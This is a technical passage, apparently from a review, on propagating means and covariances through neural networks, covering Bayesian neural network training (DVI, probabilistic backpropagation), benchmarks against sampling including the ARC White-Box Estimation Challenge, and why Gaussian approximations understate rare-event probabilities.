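So far, the weights have been fixed and the noise has come from the input. In a Bayesian neural network, the input is usually known and the weights are random, because a limited dataset leaves many weights plausible. Training requires the output distribution that these random weights produce for each example.

### What training has to compute

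Before training, every weight has a prior distribution, usually a Gaussian with mean 0. Bayes' rule combines the prior $p(w)$ with the training data $D$ into a posterior $p(w \mid D)$, which has no closed form for a nonlinear network. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $q(w)$, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts the means and variances of $q$ to bring it close to the posterior. For training inputs $x_n$ with observed values $t_n$,

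$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\sum_n E_q[\log p(t_n \mid x_n, w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w))}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)).$$

The last divergence is never negative, so the expression over the brace is at most $\log p(D)$. The left side, the log of the "evidence", doesn't depend on $q$, so raising that expression lowers the divergence between $q$ and the posterior by the same amount.

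The divergence of $q$ from the prior has a closed form when both are Gaussian. The hard part is $E_q[\log p(t_n \mid x_n, w)]$, the average fit over the random weights. The fit depends on the weights only through the network's output, so if we know the output's distribution, we can average over one or two numbers instead of thousands of weights. Moment propagation approximates this distribution, so the resulting objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on $\log p(D)$.

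The usual method, sampling the weights, gives unbiased but noisy gradients. Suppose a network has one weight and its output is $w = m + s\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a standard Gaussian, and the observation $t$ has noise variance 1. The exact derivative of the expected log-likelihood with respect to $s$ is $-s$, while the estimate from a single draw is $(t - m - s\varepsilon)\varepsilon$. With $t - m = 1$ and $s = 0.1$, the exact value is $-0.1$, but the estimates have a standard deviation of 1.01 and the wrong sign half of the time. Averaging about 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to the size of the exact derivative. Real training also averages over many examples and steps, which reduces the noise, but the variances of the weights remain hard to learn this way.

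A standard way to reduce the variance of sampled gradients is the local reparameterization trick (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015), which samples pre-activations instead of weights. In a test in *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks*, the trick needed about a fifth as many samples as weight sampling to reach the same gradient variance, and it ran about ten times as many samples in the same time. Together, these gains would cut the variance by a factor of about 50 at equal running time.

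### Multiplying random weights by random activations

Let $x$ be the input of a layer, with mean vector $m$ and covariance matrix $S$, and let $y = Wx + b$ as before, but with random $W$ and $b$. A single product of an independent weight and activation has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(Wx) = E[W^2]E[x^2] - E[W]^2E[x]^2 = \mathrm{Var}(W)\,E[x^2] + E[W]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x).$$

DVI uses the same calculation for a whole layer:

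$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,y_k) = \sum_{j,l} E[x_jx_l]\,\mathrm{Cov}(W_{ij},W_{kl}) + \sum_{j,l} E[W_{ij}]E[W_{kl}]\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,x_l) + \mathrm{Cov}(b_i,b_k).$$

The sum with $\mathrm{Cov}(W_{ij},W_{kl})$ comes from the weight noise. It contains $E[x_jx_l]$ rather than $\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,x_l)$ because a random weight adds noise even when the activation it multiplies is constant. The sum with $\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,x_l)$ is $WSW^\top$ with each weight replaced by its mean. The offsets add their own covariance. The mean is $E[y] = E[W]\,m + E[b]$.

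When all weights are independent, $\mathrm{Cov}(W_{ij},W_{kl})$ vanishes unless the two weights are the same one. The weight noise then adds $\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(W_{ij})(S_{jj} + m_j^2)$ to the variance of neuron $i$ and nothing to the covariance of two different neurons. Diagonal DVI keeps only these variances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_i) = \sum_j\left[E[W_{ij}]^2\,S_{jj} + \mathrm{Var}(W_{ij})\,(S_{jj} + m_j^2)\right] + \mathrm{Var}(b_i).$$

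For example, suppose a weight has mean 1 and variance 0.5, and the activation it multiplies is the ReLU of a standard Gaussian. The activation has variance 0.341 and average square 0.5, so the product has variance $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.341 = 0.591$. Linearisation leaves out the product of the two variances and gives 0.42.

The formula assumes that a layer's weights are independent of its input and that its offsets are independent of both. The first assumption holds if the weights of different layers are independent under $q$, since the input depends only on earlier weights. These assumptions are choices about $q$, so they cause no error in the propagated moments. But the true posterior may have correlations between weights that such a $q$ can't represent.

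With random weights, the linear step no longer turns a Gaussian into a Gaussian, because a product of two Gaussians is not Gaussian. The product of two independent standard Gaussians lies more than four standard deviations from 0 about 0.6% of the time, about a hundred times as often as a Gaussian does. DVI again relies on the central limit theorem to justify the Gaussian assumption.

The pre-activations in the first hidden layer are exactly Gaussian, because the input is fixed and each pre-activation is a weighted sum of Gaussian weights. If all the weights are independent, these pre-activations are independent too, because no two neurons share a weight. For a network with one hidden layer, the one-neuron formulas and the product rule then give the exact mean and variance of every output, and the pairwise covariance formulas are not needed.

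### From output moments to the objective

DVI's main application is regression with a network that has two outputs, a predicted value $a$ and the logarithm $\ell$ of the noise variance, so the noise can vary with the input. Write $\bar a$, $\bar\ell$, $v_a$ and $v_\ell$ for their propagated means and variances, and $c$ for their covariance. If the pair is Gaussian, the average fit to an observation $t$ is

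$$-\frac12\left[\log 2\pi + \bar\ell + e^{-\bar\ell + v_\ell/2}\left(v_a + (t - \bar a + c)^2\right)\right].$$

Gradient descent can then train the means and variances of the weights without a single random draw.

If the noise variance is a known constant, the fit is quadratic in $a$, so its average depends only on $\bar a$ and $v_a$. The shape of the output distribution then affects training only when $\ell$ is random, because the average of $e^{-\ell}$ depends on the lower tail of $\ell$, for which the formula uses a Gaussian tail.

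For prediction, DVI approximates the distribution of a new observation by a Gaussian with mean $\bar a$ and variance $v_a + e^{\bar\ell + v_\ell/2}$. The original distribution has heavier tails than this Gaussian because it is an average of Gaussians with different variances.

### What the DVI experiments measured

To check the propagation, *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 units on 500 points from a one-dimensional regression problem. It compared the propagated distributions of $a$ and $\ell$ at a single input, $x = 0.25$, with 20,000 random draws of the weights, before and after training. The agreement was excellent by eye, but the paper doesn't quantify it, and 20,000 draws give almost no information about events rarer than one in several thousand.

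In the same comparison with five hidden layers, agreement was good with 125 or 25 units per layer, and also with 25 units and skip connections, but poor with 5 units per layer.

On a Tesla V100 graphics processor, passing a batch through one layer with full DVI took about as long as drawing 300 weight samples, for layer sizes of practical interest. Diagonal DVI took about as long as one sample.

The regression tests used nine public datasets and networks with one hidden layer of 50 units (100 for the protein data). The scores below are average log-likelihoods on held-out data, so higher is better. A score 0.35 higher means the typical probability density at the observed value is 1.4 times as high. "Sampling" means 10 plain weight samples per step, without the local reparameterization trick. The models in the last two columns use the same noise level at every input.

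| Dataset | DVI | Diagonal DVI | Sampling | DVI, constant noise | Probabilistic backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.41 | −2.42 | −2.46 | −2.58 | −2.57 |
| Concrete | −3.06 | −3.07 | −3.07 | −3.23 | −3.16 |
| Energy | −1.01 | −1.06 | −1.03 | −2.09 | −2.04 |
| Kin8nm | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| Naval | 6.29 | 6.22 | 5.94 | 5.84 | 3.73 |
| Power | −2.80 | −2.80 | −2.80 | −2.82 | −2.84 |
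| Protein | −2.85 | −2.84 | −2.87 | −2.94 | −2.97 |
| Wine | −0.90 | −0.91 | −0.92 | −0.96 | −0.97 |
| Yacht | −0.47 | −0.47 | −0.68 | −1.41 | −1.63 |

DVI beat sampling on seven of the nine datasets, mostly by a few hundredths. Part of the gap on the yacht data comes from the prior. The networks in the table use an automatic rule that sets each weight matrix's prior variance to roughly the average squared size of its weights. With a hand-tuned fixed prior, sampling improved on the yacht data from −0.68 to −0.56, compared with −0.49 for DVI. The gap on the naval data stayed at about 0.3.

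Ten plain samples are also a weak baseline for DVI, which takes as long to run as 300 samples. The paper's appendix reproduces published scores for sampling with the local reparameterization trick, which were better than DVI's on five datasets and worse on four. These scores come from different code, so the comparison is imperfect, but it doesn't suggest that DVI generally predicts better.

Diagonal DVI came within 0.07 of full DVI on every dataset. These networks have one hidden layer, a fixed input and independent weights, so their hidden neurons are exactly independent. The only nonzero covariance that the diagonal version drops is the covariance $c$ between the two outputs, which makes the small gap less surprising than the paper claims. This experiment therefore doesn't show whether covariances matter in deeper Bayesian networks.

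### Before DVI: probabilistic backpropagation

Three years earlier, Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015) trained networks with propagated moments in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*. Their method is assumed density filtering with the weights as the unknown state and the training examples as observations. Each weight has a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$. For each example, the method propagates means and variances through the network, treating neurons as independent, and computes $Z$, the probability density of the observed value under the resulting output distribution. It then updates every weight:

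$$m \leftarrow m + v\,\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial m}, \qquad v \leftarrow v - v^2\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log Z}{\partial m}\right)^2 - 2\,\frac{\partial\log Z}{\partial v}\right].$$

These are the exact mean and variance of the weight after the observation, if $Z$ is exact. Backpropagation computes the derivatives. Since $Z$ comes from approximate moments, each update carries an error into the next.

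Probabilistic backpropagation originally handled only regression with constant noise. Others later extended it to classification and to correlated weights. DVI optimizes a single objective for the whole dataset and works on batches of examples, while probabilistic backpropagation processes them one at a time. In the table, the two methods seem to predict about equally well when both use constant noise. DVI was within 0.11 of probabilistic backpropagation on seven datasets and clearly ahead on the naval and yacht data. On the energy and yacht data, letting the noise vary with the input helped far more than switching methods did.

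### What came after

Wright and colleagues put their power series for the covariance into DVI and trained the same kind of network, again with one hidden layer of 50 units for most datasets. The series scored higher than the original formula on five of the nine datasets, the same on three and lower on one. The differences were at most 0.08, and on most datasets they were much smaller than the spread between random data splits. Sampling scored higher than both on the kin8nm and naval data.

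They conjecture that independent weights may limit the benefit of accurate covariances. For this architecture there is no benefit, because every pair of hidden neurons has correlation 0 and both formulas return a covariance of 0. The small differences must come from something else, such as how the variances are calculated or randomness in training.

Other work reduces the computation needed for prediction. In their overview of the field, Kuang and Lin list *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rui Li and colleagues, 2025) among both the methods that linearise and those that ignore covariances. Variational Bayesian last layers, which Harrison, Willes and Snoek introduced in 2024, treat only the weights of the final linear map as random. For a given input, the output is then exactly Gaussian, but the method can't represent uncertainty about the nonlinear part of the network.

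A paper of November 2026 drops the Gaussian output. Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, compute the whole output distribution of one random ReLU layer. The characteristic function of a random number $X$ is the average of $e^{i\omega X}$ as a function of $\omega$, and it determines the distribution completely. For a sum of independent numbers, the characteristic functions multiply. The calculation has three steps:

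1. For a fixed input, compute the Gaussian mean and variance of each pre-activation.
2. Use a closed formula for the characteristic function of each ReLU output, and multiply these functions together, with $\omega$ scaled by the output weights.
3. Apply an inverse Fourier transform to get the density.

The output weights are fixed numbers in this scheme, and the neurons must be independent. They are independent after one random layer but not after two, so the method doesn't yet extend to networks with several random layers.

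It does provide a clean test of the Gaussian shape, because DVI's mean and variance are exact for such a layer, so any error comes from the shape. On the energy data with 128 units, the total variation distance between DVI's output distribution and a sampled one averaged 0.017 over the test inputs. It reached 0.064 at the worst input, which means that DVI gets the probability of some event wrong by about 6 percentage points there. In a toy problem without training data between $-1$ and 1, DVI agreed with sampling where there was data and understated the uncertainty in the gap.

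The error can be enormous in the tail. Thompson and colleagues fitted a network with 16 random hidden units to French motor insurance claims, using a skewed Gamma distribution for the claim size. For a driver with a bad claims history, DVI and sampling with 1,000 draws both put the probability of a claim above €80,000 too low by a factor of about $10^8$. Sampling agreed with the exact calculation only when it used $10^{11}$ draws. Presumably almost all of that probability comes from rare combinations of weights that a small sample misses. The exact calculation gives the probability under the fitted model, which may differ from how often such claims really occur.

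They also write that DVI's predictive distribution is significantly distorted after only five layers, but they give no measurement. DVI's own five-layer tests showed visible distortion only with 5 units per layer. Those tests were judged by eye at one input, so they don't settle the matter either.

### Good scores from wrong formulas

A network can score well on test data even if the propagated distribution differs from the one its random weights produce, because training can adjust the weights to compensate for a wrong formula. Kuang and Lin trace this point to Frey and Hinton, who remarked in 1999 that learning can improve a bound on the likelihood even when the distribution over hidden units is incorrect.

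Their toy example uses one parameter $a$ and a standard Gaussian $Z$. The product $aZ$ has variance $a^2$, but suppose the propagation formula wrongly gives $2a$. If the data have variance $\sigma^2$, training finds $a = \sigma^2/2$, which makes the predicted variance match the data exactly. For $\sigma^2 = 1$, this gives $a = 0.5$ and a predicted variance of 1, but the true variance of $aZ$ is 0.25, and no test score computed with the same formula can reveal the error.

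The error may not matter to someone who uses the formula for both training and prediction, since the weights and the formula together make good predictions. But it matters to someone who draws networks from $q$ and deploys them, or who reads the propagated tail as the violation probability of such a network. One can check for the error directly by freezing the trained distribution, drawing many sets of weights, and comparing the sampled outputs with the propagated ones.

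In a recent benchmark, more accurate covariance formulas did not lead to better scores. Thompson and colleagues trained DVI networks with two random hidden layers of 50 units, where the covariances are no longer zero, on eight regression datasets. Diagonal DVI, which ignores covariances, scored better than full DVI on all eight. The power series of Wright and colleagues, the most accurate covariance formula of the three, scored no better than full DVI on any of them, though the series networks followed a different training recipe, which may explain part of their deficit. The exact layer has a mixed record in image classification. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 3.1% against DVI's 7.9% on a task with 100 classes, but 2.5% against DVI's 1.5% on one with 10.

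Kuang and Lin trained GELU networks with one hidden layer by sampling, so that training could not compensate for errors in moment propagation. They used eleven regression datasets and estimated the predictive mean and variance at up to 1,000 test inputs from a million sampled sets of weights. Then they propagated moments through the same networks and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a Gaussian with the sampled mean and variance. The power series became more accurate as the number of terms rose from one to five, and their closed form was more accurate still, by about a factor of ten.

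This is the right design, but the choice of network limits what it can show. With one hidden layer and independent weights, the hidden covariances are zero, so the series can introduce errors only in the variances of single neurons. It converges slowly for these variances. For the single ReLU in the previous section, even four terms give a variance of 0.336 instead of 0.341. The result is good evidence for using exact one-neuron variances, but it provides no evidence about covariances between pairs of neurons.

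Kuang and Lin attribute their method's remaining gap to multiplying random weights by random activations. Multiplying them makes the output non-Gaussian, but the product rule still gives its exact mean and variance here, and their measure compares only those two quantities. Sampling or numerical error seems a more likely cause. Repeating the test with two or more random hidden layers would show how much the Gaussian assumption and the covariance formulas matter in trained Bayesian networks.

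## Measured accuracy, and how it changes with width and depth

Several groups have compared propagated moments with long sampling runs on fixed-weight networks with 2 to 32 hidden layers. The results depend strongly on depth and width, and also on the error measure.

### How to test an estimate

Accuracy is usually measured against a sampling run much longer than anyone would want in practice. If the output has variance $s^2$, the average of $N$ random samples has a mean squared error of $s^2/N$. So if a method's squared error divided by $s^2$ is 1/1000, its estimate is as accurate as the average of 1,000 samples. This comparison works only if the reference run uses many more than 1,000 samples.

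The squared error of the mean is a sufficient test for someone who needs only the mean. If the variance matters too, one can use the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two Gaussians, one with the true mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ (estimated by sampling) and one with the propagated values $\hat m$ and $\hat s^2$:

$$\frac12\left[\ln\frac{\hat s^2}{s^2} + \frac{s^2 + (m-\hat m)^2}{\hat s^2} - 1\right].$$

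For small errors, the divergence is about $(m-\hat m)^2/2s^2 + (\hat s^2 - s^2)^2/4s^4$. It grows with the square of the errors, so a divergence 100 times larger means errors only about 10 times larger. It does not depend on the shape of the true distribution beyond its mean and variance. Testing whether the output looks like the propagated Gaussian requires comparing that Gaussian with the sampled outputs, for instance by the Wasserstein distance.

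These measures can disagree completely. The table applies them to $\mathrm{ReLU}(|x|-1)$ with a standard Gaussian $x$, the two-layer example from earlier sections.

| Approximation | Error of the mean | Divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with the true mean and variance | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Full moment matching | 0.014 | 0.056 | 0.18 |
| Linearisation (the constant 0) | 0.167 | infinite | 0.17 |

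The Wasserstein distance ranks the three in the opposite order from the other two measures. The true output is exactly 0 about 68% of the time, so the constant 0 is close to it on average, despite having the wrong mean and no variance. A rare event contributes almost nothing to any of the three measures, so a good score on them is little evidence about a small violation probability.

### Exact moment matching against the simpler methods

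Kuang and Lin ran the broadest comparison of full-covariance propagation with methods that take less computation. They drew 36 networks with three inputs and one output. Half had 5 hidden layers of 400 neurons and half had 20 layers of 100. The nonlinearities were the ReLU, the GELU, the Heaviside step, the sine and a rescaled $\Phi$, each with and without residual connections. Each network received Gaussian inputs with a variance of 0.01, 1 or 100 per input, for 108 cases in total. They computed the reference from 20 batches of 65,536 quasi-random inputs, which fill the space more evenly than independent draws.

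Each method's score was its Kullback-Leibler divergence divided by that of exact moment matching. At the largest input variance, the median score was about 33 for the unscented transform with its outer points $\sqrt n$ standard deviations from the mean, 340 for linearisation, and 2,000 for the unscented transform with those points a thousand times closer. If the errors were small, these scores would correspond to errors about 6, 18 and 45 times as large as those of exact moment matching. This conversion is rough because the errors are often not small when the input standard deviation is 10.

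The version of the unscented transform now standard in filtering did worse than linearisation, probably because it estimates the network's curvature from points very close to the mean and extends that curvature over the whole input distribution. This helps when the noise is small. With a standard deviation of 10, the network bends many times within the range of the input, so the curvature near the mean is a poor guide to the rest.

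At the smallest variance, moment matching had a lower divergence than linearisation in all 32 cases where linearisation gave a finite result. The other four cases are presumably the Heaviside networks, whose slope is 0 almost everywhere, so linearisation gives a variance of 0 and an infinite divergence. In a separate test on a deep sine network, Kuang and Lin reduced the input variance from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-8}$. The divergence of linearisation fell in proportion to the variance, and that of moment matching in proportion to the variance squared, as their theorem predicts.

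This is good evidence that exact moment matching computes means and variances better than the alternatives. But a ratio of errors doesn't show whether either error is small enough for a given purpose, and the paper doesn't compare the method with sampling at equal computation. The sample is also small, with one network per combination. Although Kuang and Lin call the networks random, they fitted 16 of the 36 (48 of the 108 cases) to ten random data points. The weights of the fitted networks are probably still closer to their random starting values than to the weights of a network trained on a real task.

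### Width helps and depth hurts

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* compares its method with sampling at equal computation. The networks are fully connected ReLU networks without biases, with $n$ inputs, $n$ outputs and $n$ neurons in each hidden layer. The weights are independent Gaussians with variance $2/n$, and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. Having $n$ independent inputs suits the method better than Kuang and Lin's three, because a wide layer then has many separate sources of noise.

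Wu, Lecomte and colleagues varied the width from 4 to 256, the number of hidden layers from 2 to 12, and the order $K$ of cumulant propagation from 1 (means and an average variance) to 4. They averaged over five random networks of each size and over all output neurons. They computed their reference from $2^{34}$ random runs, about 17 billion.

At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the factorised versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same number of operations. With 4 hidden layers the error was 10 to 100 times smaller, and with 8 hidden layers the order-4 method did worse than sampling. Quasi-random inputs improved on independent ones by a factor of 1 to 10, which closes only part of the gap in the shallow networks. Results for GELU and tanh networks were similar.

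With 4 hidden layers, the mean squared error was proportional to $1/n^K$ once the width was large, as the paper's analysis predicts. In narrow networks, raising the order could make the estimate worse, and the results were worst in networks that were both narrow and deep. The paper proves that, for a fixed depth and polynomial nonlinearities, the factorised method eventually needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor of $n$. The proof doesn't establish how wide a network must be for this advantage to appear, and it concerns the average over random weights, so a particular network can do worse.

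For depth there is only a conjecture. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect the mean squared error, divided by the output variance, to be at most

$$c_K\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K$$

for $L$ hidden layers, where the constant $c_K$ depends only on the order. Their measurements at width 256 roughly follow $L^K$ in the deeper networks. At order two, doubling the depth would therefore make the squared error four times larger, while the error of sampling does not grow with depth.

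Combined with the operation counts, the conjecture gives a rule of thumb for when propagation beats sampling. Order two takes about as many operations as $3.5n$ ordinary runs, and sampling with that many runs has a normalised error of $1/(3.5n)$. The ratio of the two errors is

$$c_2\frac{L^2}{n^2} \times 3.5n = 3.5\,c_2\,\frac{L^2}{n}.$$

So the comparison depends on $L^2/n$, and a network twice as deep must be four times as wide for propagation to keep its advantage. The factorised method at order three gives $L^4/n^2$, so the same condition applies. For the networks of width 256 above, $L^2/n$ is 0.016 with 2 layers, 0.06 with 4 and 0.25 with 8.

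### A public test at 32 layers

In 2026 ARC launched the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests. Entrants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the mean output of every neuron for standard Gaussian inputs, within a fixed number of operations. The score is the mean squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the operation budget used, with a floor on that share. Entrants may use any method, including sampling.

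Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks of width 256 with 32 layers, so $L^2/n$ was 4. The budget was $2.72 \times 10^{11}$ operations per network, enough for about 65,000 forward passes. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. Most finer detail comes from participants' write-ups, which are often AI-assisted and not peer reviewed.

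Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, ran ARC's order-two program on 40 of the challenge networks and measured a mean squared error of $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$. This is almost 100 times the error of $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ that another participant, skye_nygaard (2026), reports for plain sampling with the whole budget in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*.

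The comparison is a little unfair, because order two takes only as many operations as about 900 runs. Henry (jamesrahenry on the forum) surveyed the other write-ups in *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), and a later update to the census reports that a participant measured an output variance of about 0.04. With that variance, 900 runs would have an error of $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$. So at this depth the order-two method is slightly worse than sampling with the same computation, and it cannot use the rest of the budget unless one raises the order.

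Its typical error, about 0.008, is still only 4% of the output's standard deviation, which is small enough for an engineer who wants a rough mean. The contest rewards much higher accuracy.

Raising the order did not solve the problem. According to the census, a participant found that the error of ARC's order-three program grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 over three successive doublings of depth, where the conjecture predicts a factor of 8 each time. At order four and depth 32, the program ran out of memory on a machine with 122 GB. The update reports that another team measured growth of $L^{2.69}$ for order three and $L^{4.13}$ for order four, close to the conjectured exponents of 3 and 4. Nobody has independently checked these figures, but they agree reasonably well with the ARC paper's tests on shallower networks.

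### Why errors build up

To find where the error arises, Henry gave the order-two step the true mean and covariance at the input to the last layer, estimated from at least $10^8$ samples. The error after that one step was $1.16 \times 10^{-6}$, while the full chain of 32 steps had an error 52 times larger. The Gaussian assumption therefore adds little error in a single layer at that depth, and almost all of the full chain's error comes from earlier layers.

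He then ran the chain again and replaced part of its state with the true values at every layer.

| Replaced by the truth at each layer | Final mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $6.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Mean | $1.64 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Variances | $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Full covariance matrix | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |

Error therefore accumulates in the mean, as follows from the one-neuron formulas. If the propagated mean vector at some layer is off by a small vector $\delta$, the next pre-activation means are off by $W\delta$. The weights have variance $2/n$, so the total squared error $|W\delta|^2$ is about $2|\delta|^2$. The ReLU then multiplies the error of neuron $i$ by the neuron's average slope, $\Phi(\alpha_i)$.

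In a deep random network most of these slopes are close to 0 or 1. The weight variance is chosen to keep the average square of the neurons' outputs at 1, but by the last layer of the Phase 1 networks only about 0.04 of this is variance. Most pre-activations therefore vary little compared with their distance from the kink, so about half of the neurons are nearly always active and the other half nearly always off. The inactive half removes half of the squared error, which cancels the doubling from the weights. An error in the mean therefore passes to the next layer at full size, and each layer adds a new error. According to the census, the participant hyojun_kwon identified this undamped feedback.

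In the first hidden layer, every pre-activation has mean 0 and every slope is one half, so the squared error halves instead of staying constant. This reduction shrinks as the neurons settle into being on or off.

If the errors of different layers were independent, their squares would add up and the squared error would grow in proportion to $L$. If they all point the same way, the errors themselves add up and the squared error grows as $L^2$, the conjectured rate for order two. There is some evidence that they share a direction. According to the census, another participant found that multiplying all the order-two estimates by 0.992 cut the squared error about threefold, so the estimates tend to be slightly too large. Nobody has derived this factor.

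Sampling avoids the problem because each random run goes through the real network. Its only error comes from the limited number of runs.

### Attempts to repair the chain

The bottom two rows of the table are more surprising than the row for the mean. Correcting the covariance made the final estimate worse, apparently because errors in the covariance partly cancel errors in the mean.

Henry computed corrections for the non-Gaussian shape from true third and fourth cumulants. For one layer in isolation, they cut the squared error of the mean from $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$. When he used the same corrections in the layer-by-layer propagation, the final error rose from $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $8.8 \times 10^{-5}$. A new single-layer formula should therefore be tested in a complete deep network before anyone claims it is an improvement.

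Fitting the corrections to the chain's own states worked. Henry started at the first layer, chose coefficients that brought the chain closer to the truth, then moved to the next layer with the earlier corrections in place. The corrected chain uses 512 coefficients. Its error was about $8.1 \times 10^{-6}$ on 56 networks that he had not used in designing it, roughly one ninth of the uncorrected chain's error.

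This is weaker evidence for propagation than it looks, because the corrections need the cumulants of each layer, which the program estimates from 4,096 random runs of the network. Averaging the final outputs of those runs would give an error of about $0.04/4096$, or $10^{-5}$, so most of the accuracy is available from the samples alone. Henry acknowledges that his sampling entry, with an error of $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$, does much better, and he presents the corrected chain as a diagnosis of the problem, not as a competitor.

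The census update summarises one team's more promising method, which keeps ARC's order-three cumulants and compresses the fourth-order ones into at most four patterns per layer. On 30 fresh networks, the method cut the error at layer 32 by 77% compared with order three and 48% compared with order four, with far less computation than order four. Its error was still 7.94 times that of the best quasi-random sampling on the same networks.

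### What beat it, and a supporting role

The sampling methods in Phase 1 gained their advantage by choosing inputs carefully. Scaling the input of a ReLU network without offsets by a positive number scales the output by the same number, so one can average over the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. The entry by skye_nygaard replaces random directions with a fixed set designed to average every polynomial of degree five or less exactly over the sphere. Its graded error was $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, against $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ for plain sampling.

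This trick depends on the network having no offsets and on an input distribution that is the same in every direction, so it would not carry over unchanged to most networks in use. The exact size of the gap between sampling and propagation in this contest would not carry over either.

Propagated moments were also useful for correcting sampling estimates. The method samples the network and also propagates moments through its first few layers, where the propagated mean is still very accurate. The difference between the sampled and propagated means at, for example, layer 9 estimates the sampling error there. A fitted linear map estimates how much of that error reaches the output, and this amount is subtracted from the sampled output. According to the census update, one team reduced the final squared error by 17.6% this way (95% interval 7.8% to 26.3%), with an improvement on 34 of 50 networks.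 The gain is modest, but the method combines the accuracy of propagation in early layers with sampling, which does not lose accuracy with depth.

### Phase 2: wider and shallower

The organisers changed the networks for Phase 2 to width 1,024 and 16 layers, specifically to make cumulant propagation more competitive. They add that 16 layers is still deep enough to make depth difficult to handle. The budget is again about 65,000 ordinary runs per network.

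By the conjecture, this change should cut the normalised squared error at order two by a factor of 64, because $L/n$ falls from 1/8 to 1/64. Relative to sampling with the same number of operations, the error should fall by a factor of 16, because $L^2/n$ falls from 4 to 0.25. The 8-layer networks of width 256, where ARC's order-four method had begun to do worse than sampling, also have $L^2/n = 0.25$. The conjecture therefore suggests that propagation will perform about as well as sampling here, not clearly better.

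An early entry is consistent with this. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch*, a participant's write-up from August 2026, combines covariance propagation and sampling with weights of 75% and 25%. It reports a score 24.85% below its baseline on 100 public networks, using about 9% of the allowed computation. If the two methods' errors are independent, these weights are optimal when propagation's squared error is a third of sampling's. So propagation may be more accurate than sampling at this width and depth when the computation budget is small. The score is self-reported and comes from public networks, so it is weak evidence about the final ranking.

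AIcrowd set the submission deadline at 17 October 2026, and according to a participant's post on the same forum page, the winners will be announced on 15 November. Entries will be ranked in a new run on networks that entrants have not seen, which matters because several participants reported improvements that disappeared on fresh networks.

### Trained networks

There is much less evidence about trained networks than about random ones. AIcrowd describes white-box methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal of the challenge and as "remarkably hard", and the contest uses random networks as a tractable starting point.

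In the ARC paper, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used cumulant propagation to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, both with 4 hidden layers. They applied gradient descent to the propagated estimate of the loss. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on random samples with a similar number of operations per step. They suggest that the method's guarantees may no longer hold once the weights have moved away from their random start. Another possible reason is the networks' small width, since the method does badly on narrow networks even when the weights are random.

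Other results on trained networks do not show how full-covariance propagation behaves in a deep network trained on a real task. Thompson and McCrory's battery network and Kuang and Lin's Bayesian networks have a single hidden layer, and Krapf and colleagues did not test full covariances.

The account of error build-up doesn't settle the question, because it assumed that the weights are independent of the error in the mean, that their variance is $2/n$, and that about half of the neurons are off. These are properties of random weights, and training can change all three. If the weights respond strongly to a few directions, an error along one of them could grow from layer to layer, while an error in other directions would die out. Residual connections, which most large modern networks have, also add a copy of each layer's error to the next layer, so an error in the mean may persist whatever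 the weights are.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues suggest that a method for trained networks may have to treat the weights as a structured part plus a random part, but they have not yet built such a method.

Anyone who applies moment propagation to a trained network should test it on that network. At one input setting, 10,000 random runs are enough to detect an error in the propagated mean larger than about 0.02 standard deviations, and an error in the propagated variance larger than about 3% if the output is close to Gaussian. The test should cover several settings from the range in which the network will operate, since a network can be almost linear around one input and bend sharply around another. If the propagated mean is off, Henry's experiment helps locate the source of the error by replacing the propagated mean with the sampled one at successive layers and looking for the point after which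 the final error drops.

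## Why the result is not a bound on the probability of a violation

Let $x$ be a standard Gaussian number, let $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and require that $y$ never exceed 3. The requirement fails when $x$ exceeds 3, so the violation probability is 0.00135. The one-neuron formulas give the exact mean of $y$, 0.399, and its exact variance, 0.341. A Gaussian with this mean and variance exceeds 3 with probability

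$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.399-3}{\sqrt{0.341}}\right) \approx 0.0000042,$$

which is about 320 times too low. An engineer who relied on this number would expect one violation in 240,000 runs and get one in 740. Both moments were exact, so the whole error comes from assuming that $y$ has a Gaussian shape.

### Shape, correlation and wrong moments

Above zero, $y$ equals $x$, so it has the upper tail of a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. But half of the outputs are exactly 0, which lowers the standard deviation of $y$ to 0.584. The matched Gaussian is therefore too narrow in the tail, and the error grows quickly with the threshold.

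| Threshold | True probability that $y$ exceeds it | Matched Gaussian | True value divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.431 | 0.7 |
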